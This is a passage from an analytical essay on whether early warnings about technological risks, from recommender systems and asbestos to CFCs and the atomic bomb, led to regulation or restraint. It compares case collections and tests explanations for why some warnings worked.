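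The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra weight on these reactions mainly promoted things people loved. That is a good point about the total, but each angry reaction still pushed a post upwards. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and violent content, and used the site just as much. The extra weight had apparently caused social harm for three years without benefiting the company.

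The larger change came in January 2018, when Facebook reorganised the feed around "meaningful social interactions". The company said it wanted to show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers. By 2019 its researchers had found that the most widely shared posts were much more likely to contain misinformation. European political parties complained that the new formula rewarded attacks, and one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

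In 2020 Facebook removed part of the formula for posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it reduced engagement by much.

Narayanan offers a less sinister explanation for some of this. Platforms judge a change by giving it to some users and comparing them with others. This comparison can show whether people open the app less often, but not whether the change harms a country, because that harm reaches both groups. Companies still hesitated when they could measure the harm. Facebook trained a model to demote posts that users had rated "bad for the world". The model worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company used a weaker version.

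Facebook had also studied teenagers, and its slides from 2019 and 2020 said that Instagram made body image worse for about one in three girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Meta later pointed out that on most of the problems in the survey, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The girls' own impressions can't show what Instagram caused. But the company had enough evidence to justify a proper experiment, and it hadn't told the public what it had found.

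Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of this research. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. Within two weeks, Instagram paused its plan for a children's version.

### YouTube's change of 2019

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting false cures or claiming that the Earth is flat, without removing them. That December it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

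YouTube defined "borderline" itself and published no data that would let anyone check the figure. The best outside test came from Marc Faddoul, Chaslot and Hany Farid, who collected eight million recommendations over 15 months. They found that YouTube was recommending conspiracy videos much less often by the spring of 2019. The rate then rose again, but ended about 40% lower than when YouTube made its announcement.

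Even 40% is one of the clearest changes in this case, and it came within about a year of Chaslot's and Tufekci's warnings. Several scandals about conspiracy videos came in between, so the warnings don't deserve all the credit. No law required YouTube to make the change, and YouTube could undo it without telling anyone. Facebook reversed many of its emergency measures after the 2020 election, and Bagchi and colleagues report that some employees attributed this to the company's wish to grow.

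### The Digital Services Act

In October 2022 the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, a broad law on online platforms that also covers their recommender systems. It began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023 and to the rest in February 2024. Platforms have to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also:

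- offer at least one version of the feed that does not rely on profiling the user
- assess every year how their systems might harm minors, mental health, elections and public debate, and take measures to reduce those risks
- pay for independent audits
- give approved researchers access to data

The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue.

The first clear success of the EU's Digital Services Act involved TikTok Lite, which TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024 with a scheme that gave people points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. The Commission opened a case on 22 April because TikTok hadn't assessed the risks beforehand, and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it two days later, and in August promised never to bring it back in the EU. The scheme was easy to stop because it was only weeks old and neither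 users nor TikTok's income depended on it.

Established features have changed much more slowly. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. The fine concerned X's misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its ranking of posts.

In February 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that features such as TikTok's infinite scroll were addictive and broke the law. TikTok called this "categorically false". TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of $186 billion in 2025, which would put the largest possible fine at about $11 billion (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram (NL Times, 2026, *Addictive design*). It wants Meta to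 disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and the fine could reach $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*).

Those two cases were largely about how the apps present videos. On 6 November 2026 the Commission challenged how videos are ranked. It preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed creates "rabbit holes", because the more someone watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them it shows (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations and, as far as they knew, the first such action anywhere.

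Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that EU investigators also said TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments, but had neither analysed them properly nor set up suitable safeguards. The annual assessments were therefore useful even though TikTok didn't act on them, because they gave investigators a written record that the company knew about the risks. Facebook's critics had needed a leak to get similar evidence. The finding isn't final, and TikTok can contest it.

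### American feed laws and verdicts

Congress has passed nothing comparable, so states have acted on behalf of children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, forbids platforms to show under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers most feeds that use data about the user to choose posts. Children could still see a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. California passed a similar law that September.

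Technology companies argue that choosing what to show people is speech protected by the US constitution. In 2024 the Supreme Court broadly agreed for cases where a platform applies its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same holds when an algorithm only responds to how people behave, as engagement ranking does. In September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed most of California's law to stand for the time being.

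These laws also assume that a chronological feed is better for children, which the experiments on adults only partly support. Guess and colleagues found that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, as the legislators want, but saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

Juries have moved faster than legislators. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. Meta had lost another case in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). A judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles award (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

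Six million dollars is a trivial sum for these companies, but thousands of similar claims are pending. A verdict is weak scientific evidence, because a jury decides what happened to one person and need only find it more likely than not. Some of Meta's harshest critics also dislike the result. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns against celebrating. The usual legal worry is that a feed's design can't be separated from the posts in it, so liability for design could push websites to remove lawful speech.

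### Warnings, leaks and lawsuits

The order of events gives a rough idea of what caused each change.

| Change | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|
| YouTube recommends fewer borderline videos, 2019 | Public warnings from a former engineer and journalists, along with scandals |
| Facebook reduces the weight of reshares and anger, 2020 | Its own researchers |
| EU Digital Services Act, proposed December 2020 | Years of public criticism, and scandals over data and elections |
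| Instagram pauses its children's version, 2021 | The leak |
| New York and California feed laws, 2024 | Alarm about teenagers, which the leak had strengthened |
| TikTok Lite's rewards withdrawn, 2024 | Enforcement of the EU law |
| Los Angeles verdict, 2026 | A lawsuit |

The European proposal came out nine months before the first stories about Haugen's documents, so the documents can't have prompted it. They may have helped it through Parliament, where she testified in November 2021.

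The warnings of 1996 and 2001 don't appear in the table. Scholars and journalists discussed them widely, but they led to no rule for more than two decades. In 1996, nobody in particular was responsible for acting on them. The insiders would probably have said much the same things without these warnings, because they were describing what they had seen at work.

The early warnings may have had one late effect. The European requirement to offer a feed without profiling looks like a response to Pariser's warning about filter bubbles. If so, the warning helped produce a remedy for the harm that turned out to be the least serious. In the experiments, people who switched to chronological feeds did not become less polarized, and those on X kept following the accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

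The later warnings had more effect, changing some rankings and contributing to a binding law 26 years after van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's paper. But companies have made most of the changes voluntarily, and the strongest actions against them are still preliminary or under appeal. Nobody has measured whether any of this has made users better off.

Changing a feed is technically easy, since Facebook altered its weights by changing a few numbers, but the companies' income has come to depend on engagement. Stray and colleagues' results suggest that a less divisive feed might reduce each user's time on a platform by only seconds a day, with no reduction on X. The loss of engagement may therefore be a smaller obstacle than the companies assume.

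## What larger collections of past warnings show

Seven cases chosen for their variety can't show how warnings usually turn out. Several researchers have compiled larger collections, the largest with about 160 cases, but how they chose the cases matters more than the number.

### Late lessons

The best-known collection comes from the European Environment Agency, an EU body. Its first volume, published in 2001, contains 14 histories of hazards to workers, the public and the environment, including one on ozone-destroying chemicals. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) summarises a second volume, which added cases of established harm, such as leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and cases that scientists still disputed, such as mobile phones and genetically modified crops. The second volume also has a chapter on nanotechnology.

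Asbestos is the clearest case of a missed warning. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and described its sharp, glass-like particles. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient who had died of lung disease. The patient had said that ten others from his workroom were already dead. The committee did not add the disease to its list of diseases eligible for compensation.

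Britain's first asbestos dust rules, adopted in 1931, covered factories but not the many people who later installed the material in ships and buildings. By 1960 doctors had linked asbestos to lung cancer and mesothelioma, yet world production kept growing until the late 1970s. Britain and the EU decided on a full ban only in 1999, a century after Deane's report. The 2001 volume projected that asbestos would kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the EU over the following 35 years.

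It also cites a rare estimate of what earlier action would have achieved. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The Dutch government expected asbestos to harm 52,600 people between 1969 and 2030. A ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have saved about 34,000 of them, or about two-thirds, assuming that people obeyed it. The other third had already inhaled too much asbestos by then.

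The volumes can show how officials and companies come to neglect a warning, and how much harm can result. They can't show how often warnings are neglected, because the editors mostly picked cases in which the harm had occurred. The editors knew about this gap and, while preparing the first volume, invited industry representatives to send examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary. They received no suitable ones, even though critics of regulation had already published books of such examples.

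### The 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, went through those books. The chapter draws on an analysis that Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions:

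- Authorities suspected a risk and took a compulsory measure against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Paying for more research did not count.
- Later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed academics, campaigners, and people from industry and think tanks. This produced 88 alleged false alarms. Most came from four works, three of them by critics of environmental regulation. Hansen and Tickner then compared each claim with the latest scientific reviews.

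| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulation followed | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Removing the risk might create another | 6 | Nitrites, which can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism in cured meat |
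| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks include damage to the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had dismissed seven years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

These are the four confirmed false alarms:

- **Swine flu, 1976.** Twelve soldiers at a US army base fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. The epidemic never came.
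- **Saccharin, 1977.** The United States required a warning label because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that this does not happen in people.
- **Food irradiation.** In 1968 the United States withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, because animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no further uses until the 1980s. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found the food safe.
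- **Southern corn leaf blight, 1971.** The US Department of Agriculture had more maize planted because it expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest. The disease returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Flu and corn blight are natural diseases, so Hansen and Tickner confirmed only two false alarms about technologies.

### Are false alarms rare only by definition?

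The first condition leaves out scares that did harm even though regulators didn't act. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and vaccination rates fell in Britain, leaving children unprotected. Large studies later found no link. Hansen and Tickner don't count the case because no government restricted the vaccine, which makes sense in a study of regulation.

The standard of proof is a bigger problem. Scientists can confirm a danger by finding harm, but they can rarely prove that something is harmless, so an unfounded scare may never be settled. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

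Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, adds that they were too quick to call a risk real. For example, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions about children swallowing contaminated soil as evidence that the feared dangers of dioxin were real. Cox thinks such criteria can classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why so few false alarms turned up.

Hansen and Tickner classed 64 of the 88 cases as real risks (28), undecided (32) or false alarms (4). False alarms make up 6% of these 64 if all the undecided risks prove real, and 56% if all prove harmless, or a little less if regulators never acted on some of them. Reclassifying some of the 28 "real" risks, as Cox would, raises the share. The review is a good answer to anyone who treats the 88 cases as proven false alarms, but it doesn't show that false alarms are "few and far between".

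Hansen and Tickner also say that regulators act slowly and worry more about unnecessary rules than about missed dangers. If so, false alarms may be rare because governments seldom act on weak evidence. They could become more common if governments more closely followed the precautionary principle, which the review defends.

A better argument for precaution is that the largest missed dangers have cost far more than the confirmed false alarms. The swine flu programme cost a little over $200 million, including the lawsuits, and caused several deaths. The Dutch government expected asbestos to cost the Netherlands alone about €30 billion. But the losses from a false alarm can be hard to measure. For example, nobody has a complete estimate of how much food poisoning would have been prevented by irradiating food.

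Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms can also be useful, because all four false alarms prompted new research. This is a weak consolation, since governments could have paid for the research without making the mistakes.

### Publicised warnings from 1948 to 1971

To estimate how often warnings are right, researchers need a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, took his list from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless about public controversies over technology. In 2004 he published a study of 31 of these warnings, judging them against about 30 years of later science. The cases included thalidomide, X-rays and asbestos, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks*.

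Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. That is 58% valid, but with so few cases the true rate for warnings of this kind could easily be between about 40% and 75%.

Mazur then looked for features that had distinguished the true warnings from the start:

- **Source.** Warnings that reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners.
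- **Timing.** Warnings were more likely to be true if they appeared on their own and not amid news of other health threats.
- **Publicity.** Efforts to increase news coverage made no difference. Heavily promoted warnings were as likely to be true as the rest.

Some important warnings have been exceptions to these tendencies. Rachel Carson wrote about pesticides as a citizen, not as a scientist at a research institution, and her readers remembered two recent scares, one true (thalidomide) and one false (weedkiller on cranberries). Leading scientists warned about recombinant DNA, but the accidental epidemics they feared never happened. Mazur also identified the features from the same 31 cases they describe, so they still need to be tested on new cases.

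If the solvent warning in the earlier worked example had a 58% chance of being right, it would be well worth acting on. The expected harm avoided would rise from $1.2 billion to about $3.5 billion, and the expected waste would fall from $400 million to $210 million.

Mazur's estimate of false alarms is much higher than Hansen and Tickner's, partly because he counted false alarms whether or not anyone had regulated the risk. They also disagree about the science. Mazur counts the cranberry scare as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner call it undecided. They list seven alleged false alarms that they credit to Mazur, and they accept none of them as false alarms.

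The sample has gaps too. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the project had a pool of over 40 case studies, so Mazur must have left some out. More importantly, Lawless's book included only warnings that caused a public controversy, so something like the 1992 letter about mirror life would not have qualified. A review quoted by the publisher of Mazur's book notes that there is no comparable study of true warnings that people ignored. Mazur also asked only whether warnings were true, not whether they changed anything.

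### Technologies that people gave up

Matthijs Maas, while a researcher at Cambridge University, started from the opposite end and collected technologies that people had delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas put the list at about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more investigation. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay on the project, gives examples:

- The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the drawing board.
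- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust.
- Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era.
- Countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they had started or considered.

Many of these technologies may have failed because they were expensive or worked badly. Maas names cost as one reason for the end of nuclear-powered aircraft. He also attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. Poor batteries seem a likelier explanation, although a more popular electric car might have attracted the money to improve them.

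Maas replies that people also make the opposite mistake. Once a government has dropped a project because of its risks, observers tend to assume it would never have worked. Unbuilt technologies also leave few records, so his list may be too short. Both points are reasonable, but they make his total harder to interpret.

The nuclear programmes are the most useful part of Maas's list because the number of attempts is roughly known. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and about three-quarters of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. This is good evidence that governments can forgo a powerful technology, but much weaker evidence that early warnings lead them to do so, because alliances, treaties and expense also influenced these decisions. The list would support a stronger conclusion if someone sorted it by whether a warning came before each decision.

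### When self-governance has worked

In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for scientists or companies that had restrained themselves with little government involvement. Loke began with 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and chose six for closer study. The two most successful were the 1975 Asilomar conference and the effort by Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939–40 to keep nuclear research from Germany.

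In both, events had made the danger believable. Szilard's colleagues became more willing to withhold results as war with Germany became more serious. The Asilomar meeting followed experiments that had alarmed biologists. In nanotechnology, where there was no comparable event, self-governance failed. Loke also found that success was more likely when:

- the government seemed ready to step in
- the field was small
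- journals or large customers supported the rules
- respected scientists backed them

Loke admits the study's limits. It covers only six cases, most of them from biology, and no single factor was decisive. The cases also overlap with the histories of recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and synthetic DNA, so they add little independent evidence. People who succeed in restraining a technology also tend to publicise its danger as they go, which can make the danger look more believable in hindsight than it was beforehand.

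### Trigger events

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected events that increased pressure for new rules. Its *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) rates each event by how relevant it was to the technology in question and how much harm it did.

| Event | Relevance | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | High | Too small to measure | Stricter safety rules; no new US plants for decades |
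| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | High | Serious local damage | A US law that phased in double hulls for tankers |
| Mad cow disease in people, 1995 | Low, to genetically modified food | Deaths in one region | Rising opposition and a de facto EU moratorium on the food |
| Cloning of Dolly the sheep, 1997 | Low, to genetically modified food | None | The same |
| Covid-19, which may have started in a laboratory | Unclear, to virus research | Millions of deaths worldwide | No significant policy change |

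In this list, the response doesn't grow with the harm or even with the event's relevance. But the list can't show that the events caused the rules. By late 1975, more than three years before Three Mile Island, American utilities had already postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine, according to Hansen and Tickner. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had expected. People can easily blame an accident for a decline that had already begun.

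AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for cases where people had dealt with a severe new problem long before any such event. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and rated how far ahead people had acted, how new and severe the threat was, and whether they could learn from feedback along the way. None was a clear example. Szilard, included for comparison, scored highest with 7.2 out of 10. The year-2000 bug scored 5.8 and Asilomar 5.7.

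The survey found no clear case, but this is only mild evidence that such foresight is rare. Half an hour is very little time, and the survey classed six cases as promising, including Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant microbes.

### What the researchers concluded about AI

Several of these projects set out to learn something about AI, as did Katja Grace's study of Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Loke suggested connecting extreme risks from AI with problems people already see, such as biased algorithms, and planning in advance how to use alarming events. But the events that moved scientists in Loke's best cases concerned bombs and germs, so it isn't clear that a privacy scandal would make anyone worry about a catastrophe. Loke also thought the AI field might be too large for self-governance, unless only the few groups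 building the most advanced systems had to agree.

Maas concluded that restraint was worth studying as a backup, but he found no reliable way to achieve it in past cases. Restraint had been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and made no money during that time, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged that these conditions were weak or absent for AI.

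AI Impacts saw feedback as the main difference between the past cases and AI, because people preparing for past threats nearly always got some. Even Switzerland, planning its mountain defences, could watch other countries' wars to see which weapons and tactics worked. AI developers may also get more chances to learn than pessimists expect. But if controlling a very advanced AI system has to work the first time, none of the 20 leads is a close precedent.

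## What separates warnings that worked from those that did not

The large collections of past warnings seldom record who had to act, what they would have lost by acting, or what they could have used instead of the technology. The histories of the seven technologies do, so we can compare them. In the table, a rule counts as binding if breaking it carries a penalty, such as the loss of a research grant.

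| | Recombinant DNA | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Nanomaterials | Synthetic DNA | Mirror bacteria | Geoengineering | Recommender systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1971 | 1974 | 1990 | 2004 | 2024 | 2006 | 1996 |
| Who gave it | A biologist outside the project | Two university chemists | Toxicologists | A geneticist | 38 scientists, some of them would-be builders | Climate scientists, one of them an advocate | Two MIT researchers |
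| Years to first commitment | 3 | 1 | 13 | 5 | About 1 | 2 | 23 |
| Years to first binding rule | 5 | 4 | 19 | 22 | None yet | None in force, apart from US state bans with other causes | 26 |
| Did the feared harm come? | No | Yes, and an unforeseen hole | In rats; unknown in people | No known attack | Nothing built | Nothing deployed | Mostly not, but other harms did |
| Who had to agree | A few laboratories | A few big producers and their governments | Over a thousand companies | Five big suppliers at first, now over 700 | A few laboratories and funders | Any country, or anyone with a balloon | A handful of platforms |
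| Money at stake | Little at first | About 2% of DuPont's revenue | A growing industry | The cost of checking orders | Almost none | Little so far | The platforms' main income |
| Substitute | Weakened bacteria | Yes for sprays, later for other uses | None proven safe | The same DNA, screened | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Emission cuts, at high cost | Other rankings, at low cost |
| Triggering event | New technique, 1973 | Antarctic hole, 1985 | None | Fears about AI, 2023 | None | Plan to sell ocean carbon credits, 2007 | Scandals, and a leak in 2021 |
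| Furthest step | Compliance | Reduced harm | A few changed products | Partial compliance | Commitments | Partial compliance | Some changed rankings |
| Verdict | Procedures only | Changed the technology and the harm | Mostly procedures | Procedures only | Too early to judge | Procedures only | Ignored for two decades, then some change |

Only the ozone warning clearly reduced a harm. Some of the intervals depend on which warning they are counted from. The first commitment on recommender systems took three years instead of 23 if counted from 2016, when former employees began to speak out. The table also leaves out Eric Drexler's 1986 warning about self-copying machines and the 1992 letter about mirror life, both of which people ignored.

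### Testing the explanations

How early a warning came is a poor explanation of whether it worked. The first warning about recommender systems came when there was hardly anything to regulate, and a binding rule took 26 years. The first warning about CFCs came when the industry was already forty years old, and a binding rule took four. The CFC warning did come 11 years before anyone reported the Antarctic ozone hole, but the recommender warning also came before the harm, so warning before the harm isn't enough either.

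Starting early makes change easier for people who have decided to act, as when TikTok dropped its weeks-old rewards scheme. But usually no one has made that decision. Grandjean recalls in *Science for precautionary decision-making* that the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* named a lack of political will as an even more important factor than a lack of trusted information.

Grandjean also shows that a warning doesn't reliably lead even to research. In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency published a list of chemicals in heavy use, 13 of which lacked solid data on both hazards and exposure. He and his colleagues searched 78 journals for the years 2000 to 2009 and found 352 links to those 13 chemicals combined. Lead, whose dangers were already well established, had 25 times as many. The pattern was much the same over the next two years.

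Insiders know a technology best, but their warnings have a mixed record. Paul Berg's group succeeded because its members could stop their own experiments. Facebook's researchers had to persuade a chief executive. They reported in 2016 that the company's own tools were steering people into extremist groups, and the company changed little for years. Oil company scientists had the same problem. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Exxon made very accurate forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s and kept the findings to itself. The ozone warning, which did work, came from two chemists with no connection to the industry.

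Warnings are easier to act on when there are few decision-makers, but that isn't enough. The ozone treaty was easier to negotiate because there were few producers, yet a rule on recommender systems took decades even though a handful of platforms dominate them. The number of decision-makers explains failures better than successes. Where many people could act alone, as with small balloon launches or nanomaterials, restraint was mostly limited to those who asked permission or filled in the forms.

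The availability of a substitute doesn't fully explain the difference either. A platform can change its ranking by editing a few numbers, and screened DNA is the same product as unscreened DNA, yet both cases took more than twenty years. A substitute seems to work when the people who must switch don't lose by switching. S. C. Johnson, which could fill its cans with another gas, gave up CFCs in 1975, while DuPont, which made CFCs, held out until 1988. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes the same pattern more widely, as its few examples of responsible corporate behaviour mostly involve companies that sold or used a hazardous material rather than made it.

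Scientists accepted rules on recombinant DNA within five years although nobody had fallen ill. This is the clearest counterexample to the most popular explanation, which is that warnings work because of visible events. Events seem to help most when they point to one product. The European Environment Agency notes that regulators acted quickly on a pregnancy drug, a plastics ingredient and a pesticide after only four to seven cases of very rare cancers or reduced sperm counts. Teenage depression has many possible causes, so it is much weaker evidence that any one app is harmful.

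Whether outsiders can check compliance looks more important than whether a rule is legally binding. Scientists observed the 1974 moratorium without any threat of punishment, while half of the first files that companies submitted under Europe's binding rules on nanomaterials failed a basic check. Rival laboratories read one another's papers, and monitoring stations caught factories that were secretly making CFC-11, but nobody could tell who was selling nanomaterials or which DNA synthesis companies screened their orders well. Law still helps measures last, since Facebook could reverse its emergency changes after the 2020 election.

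Three weaker explanations survive:

- few people have to agree
- those who must switch lose little by it
- outsiders can see whether they have switched

The ozone treaty had all three by the early 1990s, and recommender systems have only the first. Mirror bacteria have the first two, but nobody can yet detect secret work on them.

Seven selected cases can't prove any of these explanations. Six yes-or-no explanations can combine in 64 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of those combinations. CFCs are the only clear success, so any trait unique to them among the cases will seem to explain that success, even the fact that they are gases. The three remaining explanations also took their present form only after the cases had ruled out simpler versions, so they need testing on new cases.

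### How responses get captured

Regulatory capture, in the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, is the process by which special interests influence what a government does. *Law Proofing the Future*, which cites him, argues that capture is most likely where a technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. This complicates one of the remaining explanations, because an industry with few producers is easier to regulate but also better able to influence the rules.

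None of the seven responses was a captured one overall, but parts of several were, or came close.

**Promoters fund the research on risk.** Senior public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, for example. According to the European Environment Agency, the industry then had a near-monopoly on research into the fuel's effects for about fifty years. Regulators had little other evidence to use.

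Among the seven cases, recommender systems come closest. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Such ties were visible in the text of only 20% of the papers. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the rest. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms behave.

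That pattern would suit the companies, since it puts the blame on users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues concede that they can't show funding caused it, and having ties to a company isn't the same as being biased. Their count of people with ties includes anyone who had written a paper with a Microsoft employee in the previous few years, on any subject.

The choice of statistical test can also favour a company. Meta's researchers used a lenient 10% threshold for significance when they reported that Facebook improved well-being. In the 2020 election experiments, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, and the researchers called this insignificant after correcting for the number of tests they had run. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out that the corrected significance level was 7.6%, which would have met the 10% threshold used for well-being. The stricter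 standard is better, but it should also apply to findings that favour the company.

Companies can also manufacture doubt by paying for accurate research. Tobacco firms promoted studies that correctly linked asbestos to lung cancer, which drew attention away from cigarettes. Because the research is accurate, this kind of doubt is hard to recognise, especially for new technologies, where much of the doubt is real. Sutcliffe (2014), in *Don't let early warnings on innovation arrive too late*, gives the example of nanoparticles. Scientists had spent decades working out how to measure their hazards, and much was still unsettled.

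Governments can neglect risks on their own, without pressure from industry. Over about two decades, the EU spent €28.5 billion on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology research, and only about 3% of it went to studying possible hazards.

**When an industry adopts a voluntary code, governments hold off on passing a law.** Synthetic DNA is the best example, although officials could have made the companies' code a condition of grants and chose not to.

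There is only thin evidence that public consultation becomes a search for acceptance. The closest example is the American citizens' forum on nanotechnology, which agencies were free to ignore. A fair test of consultation is whether the people consulted can reject a proposal. Consultation had real force in other cases, where the Saami Council's objection helped stop a Harvard balloon flight and Cambridge's city council could have kept its ban on recombinant DNA research. The European Environment Agency lists failure to involve the public among the reasons governments respond late.

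**Incumbents shape the rules.** The largest DNA companies wrote their 2009 protocol in secret, and the scientists at Asilomar decided which dangers to discuss. Neither group gained much, since each lost time or money under its own rules. DuPont profited from the ozone treaty, but the treaty also protected everyone else, so an industry's gain doesn't show that a rule is bad.

The argument for industry involvement is that regulators need what companies know. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, who are among its sharpest critics, agree that companies are often best placed to notice harm from their products. The DNA companies' own codes, for example, were stricter than the first official guidance. But a government can require companies to share what they know without leaving the judgement to them. The European Union does this by requiring platforms to assess their risks every year, and these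 assessments helped investigators build a case against TikTok.

It also helps to leave companies a way out. The European Environment Agency quotes Tee Guidotti, who studied beryllium, as saying that firms defend harmful products because of "fear, denial and risk of loss". He wants them to have room to change course, perhaps by having some past liabilities forgiven, though victims might reasonably resent this. DuPont had that room because it could sell substitutes for CFCs.

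### Leo Szilard and the atomic bomb

The letter that Einstein signed in 1939 is the usual example of a warning that brought a danger closer. Its main author, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, the year he moved to England to escape the Nazis. If a neutron hit an atom and made it release two more neutrons, those could hit two more atoms, and so on. In uranium, the eightieth doubling alone would split about half a kilogram.

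Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war, *The World Set Free*, and feared his idea from the start. He patented it in 1934 and arranged for the British government to keep the patent secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that Szilard expected a patent to stop the Germans. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he told Grace that Szilard wanted officials to take an interest and pay for research, but they didn't. Wellerstein thinks people had some reason to regard Szilard as a crank, because nobody then knew of an atom that would behave in the required way.

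In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* quotes him as expecting most people to find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in a book 45 years later.

### The attempt at secrecy

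In January 1939 Szilard learned that German chemists had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, sees the same misunderstanding in modern arguments about AI safety.

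Weart traces what happened next:

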